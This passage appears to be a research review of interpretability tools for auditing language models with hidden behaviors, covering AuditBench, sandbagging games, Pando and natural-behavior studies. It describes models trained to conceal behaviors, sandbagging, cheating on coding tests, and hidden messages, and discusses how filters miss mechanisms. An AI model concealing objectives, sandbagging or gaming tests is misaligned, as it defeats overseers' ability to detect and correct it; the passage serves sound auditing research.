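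A feature can give an auditor a lead like this without causing the behavior, as long as its label suggests a question to put to the model. *Position* (2025), a paper on what SAEs are good for, recommends using them this way, to list concepts that nobody had thought of, select those that meet some criterion, and treat them as hypotheses.

The game suited this approach because the model had been trained on text about its own behavior. When Anthropic later replicated the model, training started with synthetic documents about 52 supposed errors of reward models, such as preferring recipes that contain chocolate. A feature for the topic of reward models could therefore be a good clue to the hidden behavior, even if a feature for the topic of lying is a poor guide to whether a model is lying.

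Some methods can find the same clues without choosing any components. *Diff Mining* (2026) looks for the tokens whose logits differ most between a model and the same model before its extra training. On the game's model, the top tokens included "chocolate", "Kotlin" (a programming language that appears in another of the errors) and "AI". But this method needs the earlier version of the model, and it works best when a behavior has characteristic words. The errors it revealed also depended on which collection of text was used.

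Averaging can hide relevant features even when they exist. *43 SAE features differentiate concealment from confession*, a small study of the replicated model, found 43 features whose activity differed between answers that concealed the objective and answers that confessed it. The difference appeared in averages over the model's answers but not in averages over whole conversations. A feature that is active at a strength of 1 throughout a 50-token answer, and inactive in the rest of a 1,000-token conversation, has an average of only 0.05 over the conversation. The study also started with answers already known to be concealing or confessing, which an auditor would not have.

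Features can mislead auditors too. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), investigators looked for models that deliberately did badly on tests. They did not use SAEs during the game because training one for each model would have taken too long. Afterwards, the researchers found that features for programming errors, hedging and refusal were among the most active in some of the sandbagging models. But a refusal feature was also the most active in an ordinary model, where auditors might have taken it as evidence of sandbagging. The researchers disagreed about how much SAEs would have helped.

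### Fourteen behaviors in 56 models

A single game cannot show whether a tool works in general. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 test models from Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors. One model flatters everyone, another subtly favors Russia's interests when discussing policy, and a third gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers but treats other users normally.

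Sheshadri and colleagues trained each behavior into the model in two ways, using either example conversations in which the model shows the behavior or 40,000 synthetic documents that describe it. Many of the resulting models admitted to their behavior when asked. Models trained on documents confessed on about 51% of prompts, and those trained on conversations on about 9%. They therefore trained the models not to confess, again in two ways. One method only rewarded evasive answers, and the other, called KTO, also penalized confessions. Combining the 14 behaviors with the two ways of adding them and the two ways of hiding them produced 56 models.

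The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. In all 13 configurations it could chat with the test model, and in 12 of them it also had one extra tool. It ended each audit with up to ten guesses, and succeeded if any of them described the hidden behavior. It could therefore make nine wrong guesses without penalty, although in a real audit someone would have to investigate them. The agent audited every model 16 times in each configuration.

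| Tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Completing raw text, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Continuing an answer that the auditor began, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques without a helper | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Steering toward honesty | 22.3% |

The helper model wrote 20 or 100 varied prompts at a time and collected the responses. None of the three best tools examines the audited model's internals.

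The five tools that used the model's internal state gave mixed results. On models trained with documents and without KTO, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models trained with conversations and without KTO, they made almost no difference, and on KTO models they lowered success by 3 to 4 percentage points. SAEs and the *logit lens*, which translates a middle layer's state into predicted words, helped little with any type of model. The most useful internal tools were *activation oracles*, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's internal state, and steering based on confessions.

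SAEs clearly helped in one case. A model trained to be skeptical of AI regulation had features active for AI governance and for criticism of government. The agent asked about AI policy and discovered the bias in eight of 16 audits, compared with one of 16 when it could only chat. With activation oracles, it discovered the bias in 14 of 16.

### What the filters could remove

The agent did not see all the features in the model. The SAE tool reduced them in five steps:

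1. It ran the model on 50 prompts, such as "What are you not allowed to say?"
2. It read the model's state at layer 50 only.
3. At each token, it kept the 50 features with the highest activations.
4. A language model discarded features whose labels seemed to be about syntax, formatting or generic AI behavior.
5. A language model scored how well the remaining features at each token fitted a common theme, from 0 to 1, and the tool dropped every token that scored below 0.4.

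Sheshadri and colleagues did not test what kinds of mechanisms these steps remove, so the rest of this analysis is an inference from the tool's design.

A mechanism that needs a trigger may be inactive on fifty prompts that lack it. One test model hides messages about AI welfare in its output, but only when it believes it is writing training data for another model. Asking it about secrets may never activate that mechanism. The tool reads the prompts but not the model's replies, so it could also miss a mechanism that operates only while the model writes. None of the internal tools helped the agent find that another model favors Anthropic's researchers. The agent found this when it had the model write the user's messages, because some of the imaginary users said they worked at Anthropic.

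The SAE reads only layer 50 of Llama 3.3 70B's 80 layers, so it can't capture anything computed later. Information from earlier layers may still be present at layer 50, but in a form that the SAE represents poorly. The choice of layer made a large difference to Al Zami and colleagues' deception probes in the same base model.

The tool lists the 50 features with the highest activations, but a high activation does not imply a large effect. Suppose one feature has an activation of 20 and adds 0.01 logits per unit, for a total of 0.2 logits, while another has an activation of 2 and adds 0.5 logits per unit, for a total of 1. The tool ranks the first feature higher even though its effect is smaller. The tool could also miss a mechanism distributed across many weak features. If 100 features each add 0.03 logits, they add 3 logits together, but the tool might not list any of them.

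The filter's instructions were to exclude punctuation, single words, code syntax and features without a meaningful description, and to exclude other features "when in doubt". The hidden welfare messages consist of character codes, so features involved in writing them might well look like formatting. The filter was also instructed to keep features about goals, strategic behavior and anything surprising. That rule would cover a feature labeled "deception" but not one labeled "formal declarations".

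The coherence score favors features that share a common theme, so it penalizes a distributed mechanism whose features have unrelated labels. It can also discard a single revealing feature because neighboring features are uninformative. The instructions for this step excluded features about model identity and an assistant's communication style, but several of the hidden behaviors are matters of style, including flattery, self-promotion and a tone that grows more enthusiastic as a conversation continues. Excluding these features probably matters little for detecting flattery and self-promotion, since the agent usually noticed them in ordinary conversation.

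The logit-lens tool used the same prompts and layer but a different cut-off. It compared the model's predictions at layer 50 with its final predictions, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence

$$D(p \parallel q) = \sum_y p(y) \ln \frac{p(y)}{q(y)} ,$$

and kept only tokens where this exceeded 12. To reach 12, one layer could be almost certain of a word to which the other gives a probability of about six in a million. If the later layers merely changed the probability of a word from 10% to 20%, the divergence would be about 0.04. The cut-off therefore favors places where the model's prediction changes completely. It would drop a mechanism that settles on an answer before layer 50 and keeps it, as well as one that gently biases the choice of words.

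The researchers used these filters because the raw output was too long and noisy for the agent, and they chose the cut-offs that left the most useful evidence. They tuned the cut-offs on 12 models, which covered six of the behaviors and included none of the KTO models. Skepticism of AI regulation was one of the six, so the best example of SAEs helping comes from a behavior used to tune the tool. The cut-offs may suit other behaviors less well.

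The activation oracles provide a rough check on the choice of prompts. With oracles run on the same 50 prompts, the agent found the bias against regulation in 14 of 16 audits, so the prompts did not prevent it from finding that behavior. The SAE tool's lower score could come from its filters, its layer or the SAE itself.

### Missing evidence or unused evidence

Sheshadri and colleagues emphasize a different problem, which they call the *tool-to-agent gap*. A tool can produce good evidence that the agent fails to use, and they give three reasons why.

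Agents underuse some tools. In two thirds of the audits where they could have the model complete raw text, they never did so. This explains why a helper model made such a difference to the same technique.

Agents also follow false leads. Steering toward honesty often made models admit to faults they didn't have, and agents spent time investigating those faults. Another tool gave agents summaries of test conversations, most of them about opportunities for sabotage. Agents that read the summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents that could only chat with it. They detected a model that defers to users in 41 of 64 audits, compared with 17 for the chat-only agents, but detected a model that withholds information to protect animals in 37, compared with 60.

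Finally, agents can misinterpret useful evidence. One model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that returns the expected test results. The SAE tool listed a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which was a strong hint. The agents then asked general questions about puzzles and code, but did not check for this cheating.

The first reason can only be part of the explanation for the SAE tool. The tool takes no inputs, so an agent cannot give it badly chosen prompts. Either the agent doesn't call the tool, the agent misreads the output, or the output lacks the evidence.

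Success rates alone cannot distinguish these cases. Let $e$ be the share of audits in which the tool's output contains useful evidence, $u$ the success rate when it does, and $b$ the success rate when it doesn't. Overall success is

$$S = eu + (1-e)b .$$

Suppose $b$ is 35%. If a tool rarely provides evidence but the agent uses it well, with $e = 0.1$ and $u = 0.65$, then $S$ is 38%. If the tool often provides evidence but the agent uses it badly, with $e = 0.6$ and $u = 0.4$, $S$ is also 38%. A developer should loosen the filters in the first case and improve the agent in the second.

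Three experiments would help tell them apart.

| Experiment | If the filters remove the evidence | If the agent fails to use it |
|---|---|---|
| A judge who knows the hidden behavior reads the output before and after filtering | Evidence disappears after filtering | Evidence is still there after filtering |
| A more capable agent gets the same filtered output | Little improvement | More successes |
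| The same agent gets features that researchers have shown to cause the behavior | More successes | Little improvement |

If the judge finds no evidence even before filtering, the problem is in the prompts, the layer or the SAE. Researchers could then change these one at a time.

Sheshadri and colleagues did something close to the first experiment. A judge that was told the hidden behavior decided whether each item in a tool's output was strong evidence of it. But they designed this test for developing tools quickly, and for SAEs it used only one prompt, "What is your goal?", while the agent's tool used 50. A tool passed only if at least 10% of its items were strong evidence. A tool that produced one revealing item among 50 would therefore fail, although one good lead might be enough for an auditor.

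### Planted decision rules

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) came closer to separating the evidence from its use, because they knew exactly what each model based its decisions on. They trained each of 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B to answer yes or no according to a hidden rule. For example, a model might read ten fields describing a car, such as its price, color and condition, and decide whether to buy it. Each rule was a decision tree that used one to four of the fields.

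They also controlled what the models said about their decisions. A third of the models learned to explain the true rule, a third learned to give a false explanation based on other fields, and a third learned no explanation. This avoids a common problem in tests of interpretability tools, where a tool can seem to succeed even though the auditor could have learned the rule by asking the model. Cases without a reliable explanation may become more common, because frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026).

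Zhong and colleagues proved a limit on how much a tool can add. Let $D$ be the model's answers that the auditor has seen, $V$ its explanation, $W$ the tool's output, $X$ a new input and $Y$ the model's answer to it. The best possible gain in accuracy from the tool is at most

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2} I(Y; W \mid D, V, X)} ,$$

where $I$ is the information, in nats, that the tool gives about the new answer beyond everything else the auditor knows. If the explanation already reveals the rule, $I$ is zero and no tool can help. To add 5 percentage points, a tool must provide at least 0.005 nats.

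In each test, GPT-5.1 received ten inputs with the model's answers, plus the output of one tool. It wrote down a guess at the model's rule, and GPT-4.1 applied that guess to 90 new inputs. The table gives the percentage of the model's answers that this procedure predicted correctly. The 90% confidence intervals extend about 2 percentage points either way.

| Information besides the ten examples | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
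|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Gradient | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| RelP | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| SAE features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

The gradient method measures how much a small change in each input token would change the model's preference for "yes" over "no". Relevance patching (RelP) is a refined version of this method. When models gave no explanation or a false one, these two methods added about 3 to 5 points. SAEs, the logit lens and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit.

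Because the rules are known, Zhong and colleagues could also measure recall, which is rarely possible in an audit. For models with no explanation, the rules that GPT-5.1 wrote with RelP's help named 74% of the fields that mattered, compared with 62% with SAE features and 59% with the examples alone. For the most complex rules, which used four fields, these figures fell to 46%, 32% and 28%, so even with RelP, GPT-5.1 missed more than half of the fields.

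RelP helped more with finding the right fields than with predicting answers. A combined measure of precision and recall for the fields rose by 16.8 points, while prediction accuracy rose by 4.7. Finding the right fields didn't always improve predictions because a rule also needs the right thresholds, such as a price above $40,000, and knowing that price matters doesn't reveal them.

The gains also look smaller when compared with the results of a simple program that had no access to the models' internal states. The program generated 200,000 random decision trees, discarded those that contradicted the ten examples, and combined the votes of the rest. It scored 77.1% on models with no explanation and 78.5% on those with a false one, almost as well as RelP in the second case. The program had an unfair advantage because it assumed the rule was a decision tree. But much of RelP's gain could also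 come from better use of the examples.

### Which field is present and which field decides

To find out why most of the tools failed, Zhong and colleagues examined the tools' scores without an agent. They scored each field for 80 of the car models. The gradient methods' score was the strength of the gradient on the field's words, and the SAE score was based on the active features whose labels mentioned the field.

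They then asked what made the scores vary. A score could depend on which field was being scored, on the field's value (a new or a used car, for example), or on whether the model's rule used the field. Only the last helps an auditor find the rule. The table gives the share of the variation that each factor explained. The last two columns give the share each factor added to those before it.

| Method | Which field | Its value | Whether the rule uses it |
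|---|---|---|---|
| RelP | 3.4% | 1.9% | 55.5% |
| Gradient | 5.3% | 2.0% | 19.0% |
| Logit lens | 46.8% | 0.2% | 2.3% |
| SAE, most active features | 10.2% | 0.7% | 2.1% |
| SAE, active but generally rare features | 32.9% | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| SAE, features with the largest gradient effect | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

With the method that favors rare SAE features, labels mentioned a car's condition about 110 times on average when the rule ignored condition and 123 times when it used it. For price, the averages were 19 and 23. If a model decides by price and ignores condition, condition would therefore score about 110 and price about 23, and an auditor who trusted the ranking would choose the wrong field. RelP's average scores for the same model would be 15.7 for price and 2.5 for condition.

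Features about a car's condition are active because the prompt mentions its condition. Their labels may accurately describe the input without showing how the model uses it. Attention heads selected by which tokens they attend to have the same weakness.

The same contrast may explain why SAEs helped in the AI regulation case. Few models have active features about AI governance when someone asks about their goals, so the topic itself was the clue. A model that decides whether to obey a request by checking whether logging is off may have no active features on such an unusual topic. Its prompts already mention logging, so only the connection between logging and the decision is suspicious.

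The way researchers select features may not fully explain this result. Zhong and colleagues tried several ways to choose SAE features, including by gradient, and accuracy changed by only about 2 points. The features with the largest gradient effects had labels that almost never mentioned cars. These may have been the right features with unhelpful labels, or the SAE may have had no features for the new rule, since its training predated the rule. The analysis relied on labels, so it can't distinguish between these two explanations.

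Zhong and colleagues also had an AI agent spend about 25 hours trying to improve the method. The agent tested 78 versions, including some based on SAE features, attention and hidden states. The best version still depended on gradients and improved on RelP by only 1 or 2 points. Better use of the existing tools therefore seems unlikely to produce large gains on this task.

### Behaviors nobody planted

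Both benchmarks use behaviors that researchers added on purpose. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) studied behaviors that models already had. For example, Gemma-3-27B often made a mistake about a short function called randomNum(max, min). In 26 of 30 attempts, it gave the range of randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9, when the correct range is 2 to 11. The parameter names apparently caused the mistake, because it occurred in only one of 30 attempts after an investigating agent renamed them "a" and "b".

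The researchers collected many such experiments and used them to test interpretability tools. A predictor, usually Claude Opus 4.8, read the original conversation and a proposed edit to the prompt, and estimated the probability that the edit would change the behavior. In some runs it could also use an SAE, an activation oracle or a *natural-language autoencoder*, which describes a model's internal state in ordinary sentences. The correct answer was "yes" if the edit changed the behavior's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and "no" if the change was at most 15 points.

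None of the tools improved the predictions for either of the two models studied. The result was the same with predictors from OpenAI and Google, and when the predictor could look at more tokens or use the tools more often. An overnight search for better prompts and settings did not help either.

The tools' output changed the predictor's answers, but it misled the predictor about as often as it helped. The descriptions usually mentioned both the part of the prompt that the edit would change and the behavior itself, but they almost never connected the two. In cases where the edit did change the behavior, the natural-language autoencoder stated that one caused the other only 0.6% of the time. Similarly, the SAE labels for the car models mentioned the fields but did not indicate which ones mattered.

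The study excluded steering and activation patching, which test causes directly, because they would have let the predictor come close to running the experiment instead of predicting its result. The findings are therefore little evidence about audits that use those methods. The study also specified which behavior the predictor should consider, so it did not measure whether a tool can point to a behavior that nobody has noticed, which is where SAEs helped in the auditing games. Most of the behaviors were ordinary mistakes and odd habits that one would not expect a model to conceal.

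It is still unclear whether planted behaviors resemble those that a model acquires in normal training. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that the narrow training used to plant behaviors changes a small, easily interpreted part of a model's internal states. If so, planted behaviors would be easier to find than natural ones, and the failures on the benchmarks would be more worrying. But SAEs might do worse on planted behaviors, because the SAEs in both benchmarks were trained on models without the planted behavior and may lack features for it. An SAE trained on a model that already had a natural behavior could at least have learned such features.

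Sheshadri and colleagues also found a behavior they had not meant to plant. An AI reviewer scanned 11,060 audit transcripts and found that in about a fifth of them, the test model finished its answer and then wrote the user's next message. Nearly all of these cases came from KTO models, and the cause was a bug that had put users' messages among the answers for the model to imitate. After the researchers corrected the data and retrained the models, the rate in the worst-affected model fell from 66.3% to 0.6% on a targeted test. Reading the transcripts had revealed the behavior, but the models did not conceal it.
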